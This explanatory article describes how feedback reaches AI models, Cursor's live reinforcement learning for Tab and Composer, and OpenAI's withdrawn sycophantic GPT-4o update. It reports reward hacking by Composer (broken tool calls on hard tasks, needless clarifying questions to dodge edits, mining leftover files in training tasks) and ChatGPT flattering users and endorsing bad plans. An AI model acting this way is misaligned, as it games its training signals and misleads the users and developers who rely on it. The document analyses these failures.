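# How feedback from users and experts is collected and used to correct AI systems

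## What feedback on an AI system is and how it reaches the model

Feedback on an AI system is information about the quality of its outputs from its users or from experts who judge its work. The organisations that run these systems collect it after release because users ask questions that the organisations did not think to test. Some feedback is deliberate, such as a click on a thumbs-down button. The rest comes from records of users' behaviour, such as a log showing that a programmer deleted a line of code an assistant proposed.

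Many of these systems are large language models, programs that write text piece by piece and whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights before release, and ordinary use does not change them. A user who points out a mistake to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, may get an apology and a better answer in the same conversation, but the next person to ask the question may get the same mistake. A correction outlasts the conversation only if somebody stores it and uses it to change the system.

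### Kinds of feedback

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether 2100 will be a leap year, and the assistant says yes because 2100 is divisible by four. This is wrong because a year ending in 00 is a leap year in the Gregorian calendar only if it is divisible by 400, and 2100 is not.

Corrective feedback marks an output as wrong or supplies the correct output. A thumbs-down on the leap-year answer only marks it as wrong. The reply "No, 2100 has 365 days" is more useful because it also gives the right answer.

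Explanatory feedback explains why an output was right or wrong, or corrects the model's reasons. Here it might be "Being divisible by 4 is not enough for years ending in 00; they must be divisible by 400." That rule also covers 1900 and 2200, which the user never asked about. Explanatory feedback can also catch a false reason behind a correct answer, which a plain correction would miss. For example, the assistant might have said that 2100 is not a leap year because no year ending in 00 is one. *Talking Back* (Dix, Turchi and colleagues, 2025), a paper on what people can tell an AI system beyond giving it examples, describes an expert who agrees with a model's output but rejects its reason.

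Confirmatory feedback is a sign of approval for an output, such as a thumbs-up, an accepted suggestion or a clinician's agreement. The false leap-year answer can receive it as easily as a true one. A user who does not know the rule about 400 sees a confident reply with a plausible reason and clicks the thumbs-up. The click records what the user believed at that moment, not whether the answer was correct.

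Any of these can be explicit, when the user gives it on purpose (a rating, an edit, a typed correction), or implicit, when the organisation infers it from the user's behaviour. Copying "29 February 2100" into a calendar suggests approval, while asking again in other words suggests doubt. Closing the window could mean either. Dix and colleagues give clicks on search results and records of purchases and viewing as familiar implicit signals. Such signals accumulate quickly because they require no effort from the user, but somebody has to guess what they mean.

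### From a reaction to a changed system

Feedback passes through six stages before it changes an AI system: capture, interpretation, vetting, use, testing and release. Organisations may merge or automate some of these stages, and feedback can drop out at any of them.

Capture means recording the feedback. A thumbs-down means nothing without the question and answer it refers to, so the service has to store them together. The product's design limits what users can express. Microsoft advises designers of AI products to let people state their preferences during regular use and to make wrong outputs easy to edit. These two features produce different records. A user can convey the rule about 400 in an edited answer or a text box, but not with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

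An organisation then interprets the record to reach a judgement about the output. The thumbs-down on the leap-year answer may mean that the answer was false, or that it was too short for someone who wanted a list of leap years. To find out, the organisation can ask the user to pick a reason or have someone read the exchange. Google does the latter for some conversations with its assistant, Gemini. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, human reviewers assess whether responses were low in quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. A thumbs-down can therefore lead to a full correction, although it comes from the reviewer rather than the user.

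Free-text feedback is easier to interpret but harder to generalise from. Dix and colleagues imagine a recruiter who prefers one candidate because of a doctorate and many publications, and later prefers another because of industrial experience and large grants. Each explanation applies to similar cases, but a system that treated either as a general rule would learn something the recruiter didn't mean.

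Vetting covers any check that decides which feedback may change the system and how much weight it gets. The organisation can compare a correction with a reliable reference, or give more weight to people with known expertise. It can also look for suspicious patterns among accounts, since some people deliberately give false feedback to change the model (feedback poisoning). Some vetting happens while the person is giving feedback. When a user's new label seems to contradict earlier ones, FRANK, a system that Dix and colleagues discuss, shows the user a very similar case that they labelled differently. The user can then revise either label or keep both. This should catch slips, but it would do little against a user who is consistently wrong. A majority vote has the same weakness, because if most people believe that every fourth year is a leap year, the vote will confirm the error.

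At the use stage, the organisation uses the feedback to change the model's weights or something outside them. It then tests the changed system against the old one. The tests have to include questions that the feedback didn't cover, because a model trained to answer that 2100 is not a leap year may start answering, wrongly, that 2000 was not one either. The organisation then releases the new version, either to everyone at once or first to a small share of users, and their reactions begin the next round. Repeating this process so that each round builds on the last is called continual learning. From the second round on, people are reacting to outputs that earlier feedback helped to shape.

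### Where a correction can land

Feedback has the broadest effect when it is used to change the model's weights, but that effect is also the hardest to control. The change reaches every user of the model, and it can also alter answers on unrelated topics, because the same weights are used for many purposes.

A stored memory or instruction is a narrower correction. The system saves a note ("years ending in 00 must divide by 400") and supplies it to the model with later questions, which changes the output but not the weights. Google says some Gemini users can review and change a summary of what the assistant remembers about them. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, memory governs how the chatbot personalises its responses, while a separate setting governs whether conversations may help to improve the company's models. A user who sees ChatGPT remember a correction therefore cannot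 tell from this whether it will benefit anyone else.

Developers can also add the correction to a test set, a collection of questions with known answers that they use to check each new version. Adding "Is 2100 a leap year?" with the answer "no" would not change the present model, but it could lead developers to hold back a later version that repeats the mistake. They have to keep such questions out of the training data, or a model may pass only because it has memorised the answers.

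Finally, feedback can change a developer's written rules for how a model should behave. A single calendar error is hardly reason to change them, but hundreds of complaints that the assistant confidently states incomplete rules might lead the developer to write that it should check for exceptions first. The new rule takes effect once the developer adds it to the model's instructions or uses it to train and grade the model.

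### An early map of the problem

Someone still has to decide which change a piece of feedback calls for. *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem for experts such as doctors, lawyers and social workers, who know their subject but don't build models. It divides their feedback into two levels. Observation-level feedback is about how the model should behave on particular cases, such as "2100 is not a leap year". Domain-level feedback is a general statement about the subject, such as "a year ending in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400".

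They placed three kinds of update on the other side, which follow from the mathematics of supervised learning, where a model is trained on examples with known answers. The practitioner, who builds or maintains the model, has a dataset D, a loss function L that measures the model's error on each example, and a space Θ of possible settings for the model's parameters (its weights). Training looks for the setting in Θ that minimizes the total loss over D. Feedback can therefore change the dataset, the loss function or the parameter space.

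The same request can be met in any of these three ways. In an example from the paper, a model predicts which project proposals will get funding, and a public official wants its estimate to rise as the population concerned grows. The practitioner can add or remove examples until the data show that pattern. A second option is to add a penalty, so that the new loss is L′ = L + λR, where R measures how badly the model breaks the official's condition and λ sets the penalty's weight. A third is to search only among models that cannot break the condition. These options differ technically, and someone other than the official has to choose between them.

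Two levels and three updates give six combinations, for each of which Chen and colleagues found existing techniques:

| | Change the data | Change the loss function | Change the permitted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Domain-level feedback** | Add rotated copies of images after an expert states that rotation should not matter | Penalise breaches of a stated condition, such as fairness between groups | Choose among candidate models, or edit the weights of a simple one by hand |
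| **Observation-level feedback** | Ask experts to label selected cases, or record their decisions at work | Infer a condition from judgements on cases, or train on experts' explanations of them | Add, remove or redesign the features the model relies on |

A general statement can supply many labels if a practitioner can turn it into a program. The paper gives the instruction that all individuals under 18 should receive a negative label, which a short function can apply to any number of unlabelled records. Similarly, a few lines of code could use the leap-year rule to label every year for the next millennium. Much of what experts care about is harder to program, and Chen and colleagues name social norms and ethics as difficult to put into a precise formula. They also found that the research had seldom drawn on non-technical experts.

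The map has gaps that matter for present-day assistants. It leaves out reinforcement learning, which chatbot developers rely on heavily. It aims for a model that better reflects the expert's preferences, so neither axis covers checking whether the expert is right. None of the six boxes covers feedback that no model should do the job, though the authors acknowledge in a footnote that this is sometimes an expert's most valuable feedback.

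### How training changes the weights

Fine-tuning is the simplest method. Trainers pair the question with a corrected answer ("No, years ending in 00 are leap years only if they are divisible by 400"), and an algorithm slightly adjusts each weight to make this answer more probable. They do the same with many other examples, which should include 1900, 2000 and 2200, since a model can learn one fact about 2100 without learning the rule. The method needs somebody to write the right answer, which a thumbs-down doesn't provide.

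Reinforcement learning with a reward model can work from judgements alone. According to Anthropic, the company behind the assistant Claude, the process begins with the model producing several responses to one prompt, which human reviewers evaluate for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. In the usual form of the method, trainers then build a second model, the reward model, to predict such judgements. It gives each answer a score r, and training fits the scores so that the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the odds are even; if A scores 2 points higher, about 88 people in 100 would choose it.

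The assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is often done with policy gradients, a family of methods that adjust the weights according to the reward each output received. The reward model is useful because it can score millions of answers that no person has read. But its scores only predict what raters would approve, so if raters tended to like the brisk, false answer about 2100, the reward model will learn to score it highly.

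Preference tuning does not use a separate reward model. Its best-known version, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), takes pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. It scores each answer by comparing the model in training with a frozen copy from before the training. The score is β × log(p_new / p_old), where p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the model in training and the frozen copy give to the answer, and β is a constant. If the frozen copy gives the false leap-year answer a probability of 0.6 and the new version gives it 0.3, the ratio is one half and the score is negative. DPO puts these scores into the same logistic formula and changes the weights to raise the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

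Thumbs ratings fit this badly because the user judges one answer, with no second answer to the same question for comparison. A service can create pairs by showing two responses side by side, or by treating a user's edited version as preferred and the original as rejected, but most ratings come with neither. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) doesn't need pairs, only a question, one answer and a mark of good or bad. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who studied how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. KTO computes much the same score as DPO and compares it with a reference point, an estimate of how far the model as a whole has drifted from its frozen copy. Training pushes the answer's score above that point for a thumbs-up and below it for a thumbs-down. Trainers can also weight the two kinds of mark differently, which helps when one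 greatly outnumbers the other.

KTO only solves a problem with the format of feedback. If the user who did not know the rule gave the false answer about the year 2100 a thumbs-up, KTO will work as designed and make that answer more probable.

### What the assistants' terms provide

A company can use a rating in any of these methods only if it is allowed to keep the conversation and train on it. Under the terms of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as of late 2026, a rating overrides a user's refusal to have their conversations used for training, which users may not expect.

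Personal accounts on ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans share data for training by default, and users can switch this off. Even then, if they click thumbs up or thumbs down on a response, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) say the company "will" train on material that Claude users have given feedback on, even if they have opted out. Its help page for the same accounts, *Is my data used for model training?*, says "may" instead. When Gemini users turn off the Keep activity setting, Google does not use their new chats to improve its models unless they submit feedback. These provisions allow companies to use feedback but do not commit them to acting on a particular rating.

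The companies differ in how much text they collect with the click. OpenAI and Anthropic both refer to the whole conversation. Anthropic also includes the user's custom styles and preferences, but not raw content from connected services such as Google Drive unless the user has copied it into the chat. When Keep activity is off, Google collects context that includes the user's chats from the last 24 hours and any content in them, including uploads and data from connected apps. Under that wording, a user who gives feedback on an answer about leap years could also send Google their chat about a medical letter they had discussed that morning.

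Anthropic stores rated conversations for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID before using them. Since 2025, it has also kept chats that users allow it to train on for up to five years, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. Google keeps reviewed feedback and the related conversations for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* gives no separate period for rated chats. The company keeps ordinary chats until the user deletes them, then schedules them for removal within 30 days unless it has already separated them from the account or must keep them for security or legal reasons. OpenAI could therefore keep a rated chat after the user deletes it if the chat had already been separated from the account.

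By contrast, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic trains on content from business accounts unless the customer agrees, but here too feedback can count as agreement. In OpenAI's Playground, where developers try out models, members of organisations that have enabled the feature can choose, when they click thumbs-down, to share the conversation up to that point, including uploaded files, according to OpenAI. Anthropic may train on Claude chats that a user has reported through the thumbs buttons, according to the business version of its *Is my data used for model training?* An employee's click can therefore release text that the employer had kept out of training. Anthropic lets the owners of Team and Enterprise plans turn the buttons off for their whole organisation.

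## Cursor: training a code assistant on accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI models, made by the company Anysphere. One model, Cursor Tab, suggests the next edit while a programmer types. Another, Composer, is an agent that takes a request in ordinary language, then reads files, runs commands and changes the code itself. Anysphere has trained both on users' reactions, releasing new versions as often as several times a day. The ChatGPT update in the next section came out of a much slower cycle.

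### Suggestions in Cursor Tab

Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Tab predicts what they will do next. If the model is confident enough, the editor displays the prediction, and the programmer either presses the Tab key to accept it or carries on without it. This implicit feedback is plentiful. Jain (2025) reported in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day.

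Cursor wanted to use these reactions to reduce unwanted suggestions, which distract people. A better model would avoid some of them, but others are guesses that no model could get right. A programmer who has just opened an empty file might write almost anything, so it is best to suggest nothing.

One way to achieve this is to put a filter in front of the model. In 2022 Parth Thakkar found one in GitHub Copilot, another code assistant. A small statistical model computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed no suggestion. Jain's best guess is that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. Cursor preferred to change Tab itself, which had already learned far more about code than 11 features could convey.

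### A reward for knowing when to suggest nothing

Tab's training needed a reward that favours showing a suggestion in some situations and nothing in others. A reward of 1 point for each accepted suggestion and 0 otherwise would encourage too many suggestions, because even one with a 1% chance of acceptance would be worth showing. Aiming for the highest possible accept rate would encourage too few, since a model that only suggested closing brackets might do very well on that measure and be almost useless.

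Jain gives a simplified version of Cursor's solution. Suppose the company wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the chance that the user will accept it, p, is at least 25%. It can then assign a reward of +0.75 to an accepted suggestion, −0.25 to a rejected one and 0 when Tab shows nothing. The expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

If the probability of acceptance, p, is 0.4, then out of 100 suggestions shown, 40 earn 0.75 each and 60 lose 0.25 each, for an average reward of 0.15 per suggestion. At p = 0.1, the average reward is −0.15, so Tab does better to show nothing. The same method works for any threshold t, with a reward of 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection.

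Training rewards the model for acting according to whether p is above the threshold, so nobody has to calculate p for each suggestion. Jain presumes that the model learns some internal representation of this. The reward Cursor uses in practice is more complicated, because it also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the possibility of jumping to another place in the code and suggesting more there.

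### The policy gradient

Cursor uses a policy gradient method to turn these rewards into new weights. The "policy" is the Tab model, seen as a rule for choosing what to do in each situation. Its choices are partly random, so across millions of requests it tries many different suggestions. The update to the weights follows the formula

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇log π(a | s, θ) × R(s, a) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, s is the state of the user's code, and a is the action, which is either a particular suggestion or none. π(a | s, θ) is the probability that the model takes action a in state s, and R(s, a) is the reward it earned. J(θ) is the average reward, which Cursor wants to raise. ∇ means the direction of change in the weights that raises the quantity after it fastest, and E means an average over many requests.

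For each suggestion that Tab showed, the trainers work out which change to the weights would have made it more probable. They multiply that change by the reward, which is 0.75 if the user accepted the suggestion and -0.25 if the user rejected it, and average the results. If users accept only one suggestion in ten, the nine rejections total -2.25 and outweigh the single 0.75, so the suggestion becomes less probable. Silence then becomes more probable, even though its own reward is 0, because the probabilities of all the possible actions must add up to 1.

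The formula holds only if the average covers actions chosen by the model being trained, which is what "on-policy" means. A single update changes the model slightly, so the stored reactions are to suggestions from the previous version. Suppose the old version tended to suggest a loop at some point in a program and the new one suggests a call to a library. The log contains users' reactions to the loop but none to the library call.

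To find out, Cursor has to release the new version to users. In September 2025, releasing a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and collecting the data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours. At its average traffic, Tab would receive 25 to 33 million requests in that time.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Jain does not give the accept rate itself, but if, for example, users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of every 79, and the number they rejected would fall from 70 to about 49. The new model therefore distracted programmers much less without giving them noticeably more help.

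The accept rate is also a weak measure of whether the code was right. A programmer decides in a moment whether to press Tab, and in the simplified scheme an accepted line with a bug gets the full reward of 0.75, even if the programmer deletes it a minute later.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer's users judge more than a line or two of code at a time, and Cursor tracks what happens to the code afterwards. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described the method in March 2026 in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, six months after the post on Tab.

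Most of Composer's reinforcement learning takes place in simulation. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the model attempts the same coding task several times in a simulated Cursor session, and training favours the better solutions. The simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but the programmer's behaviour is much harder to reproduce. Training on live use avoids this problem because the users are real.

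Live training has its own drawbacks. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies infrastructure for the training, explained that a model in simulation can try one task 16 or even 128 times, so the trainers can compare good and bad attempts. A user's request produces only one attempt. If the user is unhappy with it, Composer may have done badly or the request may have been close to impossible, and the trainers can't tell which from a single result. Jackson and colleagues describe the signal as noisy and say that making progress takes large batches of data.

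A failed experiment also wastes a real user's time. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2 at Cursor, said the model has to be good before live training starts, because people would stop using a bad one and the company would get no feedback.

In each cycle, software in the editor records how users respond to the current version of the model. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) from these interactions, condenses them into rewards and calculates new weights. It then tests the updated model on several benchmarks, including CursorBench, a collection of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. If the tests show that the model has not become significantly worse, Cursor releases it to users of Auto, the setting in which the editor picks a model for them. Each cycle takes about five hours.

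The tests evaluate the new model, not the feedback. Jackson and colleagues don't describe any way of checking whether a user's reaction was sensible or honest, which matters for the attacks through code feedback covered in a later section.

Cursor has not published the reward. On the podcast, Cassano said only that the company looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about an output. Elsewhere, Cursor describes two measures it uses to evaluate its agent. One, the Keep Rate, is the fraction of the agent's code that is still in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. For the other, a language model reads users' replies to judge whether they were satisfied. Both use later evidence than a press of the Tab key. If a programmer accepts an edit and rewrites it an hour later, the Keep Rate can reflect the rewrite.

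Jackson and colleagues report an A/B test of Composer 1.5, in which some users get the new version and others the old one:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three measures improved, but the changes in persistence and dissatisfaction are small, and the post does not give the number of users, the length of the test or the margins of error needed to assess them. It also does not make clear whether the percentages are relative. If 80% of edits had persisted before, a relative rise of 2.28% would bring the figure to 81.8%, while a rise of 2.28 percentage points would bring it to 82.3%.

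The reward probably relied on the same signals as the test. If so, the figures show that training improved the signals it was optimizing, which is weaker evidence than, say, fewer bugs in the finished software. Cursor also reported the results for both Tab and Composer itself, and outsiders cannot repeat the tests without access to its users.

### Two reward hacks in production

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking, in which training raised Composer's measured reward in a way that defeated the reward's purpose.

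One involved tool calls, the structured commands that Composer writes to read a file or run a program. If a command is malformed, it fails. Cursor originally discarded every example with an invalid call, so these examples had no effect on training.

On tasks that Composer was likely to fail, ordinary attempts tended to get a negative reward, so training made similar attempts less likely. The team discarded attempts with broken calls, so training never made those less likely, and they gained probability as ordinary attempts lost it. Composer ended up producing broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues call this deliberate, although the process needs no intention on the model's part. They do not explain how the team noticed the problem. The team fixed it by keeping the examples with broken calls and counting them as negative.

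In the other case, Composer began to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and a bad edit could lower that reward. A question contained no code, so asking one avoided the risk. This case was subtler because asking is often desirable. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, such as when a programmer writes "clean up the login code" without saying which part. But Composer also asked when the user may simply have wanted the work done.

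Tab's reward has a similar feature, since showing nothing earns 0. This works as Cursor intended, because a Tab user has not asked for anything. A Composer user has made a request, so a model that keeps answering with questions is failing them. Jackson and colleagues report that, because of a quirk in the reward function, asking remained safer than editing however rare edits became, and that the editing rate would have fallen steeply without intervention. The team caught the problem by monitoring measures such as the percentage of edits over time, and changed the reward function until the rate stabilised. They do not publish either version of the function.

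### Whether real users expose reward hacks

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also makes it harder for a model to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users react badly when they can't finish their work, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". They add that this depends on the reward capturing what users want.

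Neither of Cursor's own cases met that condition. Users who ran into broken tool calls were presumably annoyed, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so their annoyance could not affect the training. With the clarifying questions, the live reward was itself causing the problem. Users' behaviour supplied evidence of the fault, but the team had to find it outside the reward, by watching a separate number.

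The contrast with simulation is also less sharp than claimed, because developers can catch hacks there without user complaints. Cursor's May 2026 post *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes hacks in artificial tasks where the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover the deleted function's signature (its name and inputs). In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the machine-readable form of a program, to reconstruct an interface it needed. Cursor found both with monitoring tools that use AI agents.

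Feedback from real users helps expose faults that they notice and the company tracks, but it is much less help with faults in code that appears to work. For example, Composer might write a login form that inserts whatever a visitor types straight into a database command. The form works when the programmer tries it, so they keep the code and don't complain, although an attacker could later use the form to read the whole database. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security hole may take months to be discovered. If the unsafe version is also quicker to produce, training on these signals could even favour it.

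Cursor's tests before release might catch such a fault, but they have weaknesses too. Cursor disclosed in *Introducing Grok 4.5* that it had accidentally included an earlier copy of its codebase in the model's training data. This gave Grok 4.5, which Cursor trained jointly with SpaceXAI, an advantage on CursorBench, whose tasks come from Cursor's engineers. The company does not know how large the advantage was. Grok 4.5 is a later model than the ones in the A/B test, but the incident shows that a company that trains on its own data can accidentally compromise the test meant to check the result.

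### Later Composer models and similar loops

Live feedback appears to be a small part of what makes Composer better. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench against 44.2 for Composer 1.5, and Cursor's researchers credit further training on code and simulated reinforcement learning for its strength. On the podcast, Dzhulgakov called live training the "cherry on top". Outside assessments cannot isolate live training's contribution. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, compares two finished models, Composer 2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on coding ability and price.

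The post on Composer 2.5 focuses on a weakness of both simulated training and the live loop, though it does not mention the live loop. A single reward at the end of a long task gives little indication of where the model went wrong. If a model made hundreds of tool calls and one of them was to a tool that does not exist, the final reward would hardly change.

To correct such an error, Cursor inserts a short hint where it occurred, such as a list of the available tools. With the hint in its context, the model assigns a lower probability to the wrong tool and a higher probability to a valid one. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves more like this without the hint. The hint is much more like a user's explanation of a mistake than an accept or reject signal, but it comes from Cursor's training process, not from users.

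As agents take on longer jobs, Jackson and colleagues expect users to return only every few hours, so Cursor will have less live feedback to collect. Each piece of feedback should be clearer, because the user will be judging a complete result. Cassano added that Cursor, which had been trying to shorten its release cycle, would eventually have to lengthen it again.

Cursor also uses feedback to improve Bugbot, its automatic code reviewer, without changing the model's weights. Bugbot comments on changes that programmers propose to a codebase. According to Cursor's *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support*, it generates candidate rules from reactions and replies to those comments, and from what human reviewers write. It adopts a rule when enough feedback supports it and disables one that stops being useful. The rules act as extra instructions, so a team can manage them on a dashboard. Tab and Composer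 offer no equivalent, since nobody can remove the effect of one misguided reaction from a model's weights.

Other companies have tried live training. *RL in Real Life*, an article from the investment firm Greylock, names Cognition alongside Cursor as an early adopter of reinforcement learning from accepted code suggestions.

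## ChatGPT, April 2025: user ratings and the sycophantic update

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and it became ChatGPT's default model. Over the next year, the company released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. The April 2025 update made ChatGPT so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew it within days. A sycophantic model tells users what pleases them, even when it is inaccurate or against their interests.

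The fullest account of the episode is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It monitored early use over the weekend and by Sunday could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model with every conversation. This partial fix was quick because it needed no new training. On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

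By then users had posted many examples. One had asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). That New York Times investigation was based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Willison (2025), in *30th April 2025*, highlighted a post by a Reddit user who said ChatGPT had called an absurd business idea genius and advised spending $30,000 on it. OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

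The late-March version that OpenAI restored in the rollback was also sycophantic, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. Experts told Fortune (2025) that there was no easy fix, and that a full one would probably require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

### How a second reward can change which answer wins

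OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, each with its own weight in the combined reward. The signals cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's written rules for its models' behaviour), and whether users like it.

The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI does not explain what the primary signal measures.

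An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a user asks whether to open the soggy cereal café, and the model might give either a candid answer or a flattering one. The primary reward favours the candid answer, while the reward from users' ratings favours the flattering one:

| Illustration only | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Reward from ratings | 0.40 | 0.90 |
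| Total if ratings have 20% of the weight | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Total if ratings have 40% of the weight | 0.64 | 0.66 |

If ratings have weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, the totals are 0.8 − 0.4w for the candid answer and 0.5 + 0.4w for the flattering one. The flattering answer scores higher when w exceeds 0.375. The candid answer still has the same lead on the primary reward, but that lead counts for less in the total.

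Two changes that are harmless separately can also cause problems together. With 35% of the weight on ratings, the candid answer still scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.64. Suppose better memory lets the model flatter users about things they told it last week, raising the flattering answer's ratings score from 0.9 to 1. If training ignored ratings, the change would make no difference. With ratings at 35%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.675 to 0.66. The April update included changes to memory, and OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

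OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". The update also brought in fresher data, among other changes. To separate their effects, OpenAI would have to run an ablation, which means training versions that each leave out one change and comparing them. It has published no such comparison. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more firmly that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Their account supports OpenAI's explanation but comes from the same internal investigation.

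It is also unclear how new the use of ratings was. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the longer account, lists thumbs ratings among the signals the company already used to teach its models. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4o on users' choices between two responses, which ChatGPT asked for millions of times a day, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily in this way showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning.

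These earlier signals could help explain why the March version was already sycophantic. The ratings reward was added in April, so it can explain only the later increase in sycophancy.

### Why the checks let the update through

Before a release, OpenAI runs a new model on sets of prepared questions, tests its safety and has experienced staff talk to it. It then gives the model to a small number of users in an A/B test. The April update's results on the prepared questions generally looked good, but no test in the release process tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, while sycophancy also affects users who mean no harm, such as someone who wants praise for a bad business plan.

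OpenAI already knew about the risk. Fortune pointed out that OpenAI's Model Spec warned that sycophancy "erodes trust" and ruled out flattery and constant agreement. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some AI experts were astounded that OpenAI had no such test.

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of the model and chose a handful with the best scores on intelligence and safety. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in A/B tests, users preferred the responses of one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

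OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better thumbs ratings, which are also among the measures in the A/B tests it considered when deciding to launch. Good test results were therefore to be expected, and were weak evidence that the model served users well.

The only warning came from expert testers. OpenAI says that some of them felt the model was "slightly off", but that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a much more specific warning. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI overruled staff who had correctly identified the problem. The company released HH because the users who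 had tried it reacted well, and later said that this was the wrong call.

It is unclear why users in the A/B test liked a model that others mocked within hours. In its first post, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Flattery may be pleasant in one reply but tiresome or harmful over a month. But the complaints came from ChatGPT's most vocal users, who may not be typical, and many others may have kept enjoying the new version. If so, it would have done well even in a much larger A/B test, because people liked the behavior that was at fault.

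### Whether to train on approval at all

Some former OpenAI staff drew a stronger conclusion than the company did. Ryan Lowe responded that including thumbs-up data at all was risky, because he did not think anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong. Emmett Shear, who according to VentureBeat ran OpenAI for 72 hours, called its way of training on user feedback misguided and predicted more incidents of the same kind. He argued that too much reinforcement learning leads a model to exploit whatever signal it is trained on. He thought this was tolerable when the signal is a maths test, where the model may produce answers that pass without being right, but he said that a model trained on signals from users will learn to manipulate them.

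On this view sycophancy is a form of reward hacking, like Composer's habit of asking questions to avoid risky edits. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* similarly describes it as exploiting human judges' quirks without improving the answers. Unlike Composer's users, who got less of what they had asked for, a flattered user may be delighted.

OpenAI says ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. This reason supports using thumbs-down ratings more than thumbs-up ratings, which were Lowe's concern. A company could have people read the answers users rejected and correct the real faults, without ever rewarding a thumbs-up. The company would still need these reviewers because a user may also reject an honest answer about a café.

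### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over behavioural problems, such as deception or a bad personality, even when A/B tests look good. It said it might let volunteers try some models before release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

The company's promises about ratings were weaker. It said it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but satisfaction is still a form of approval. If the company measured it by whether users came back, HH would have scored well on that too.

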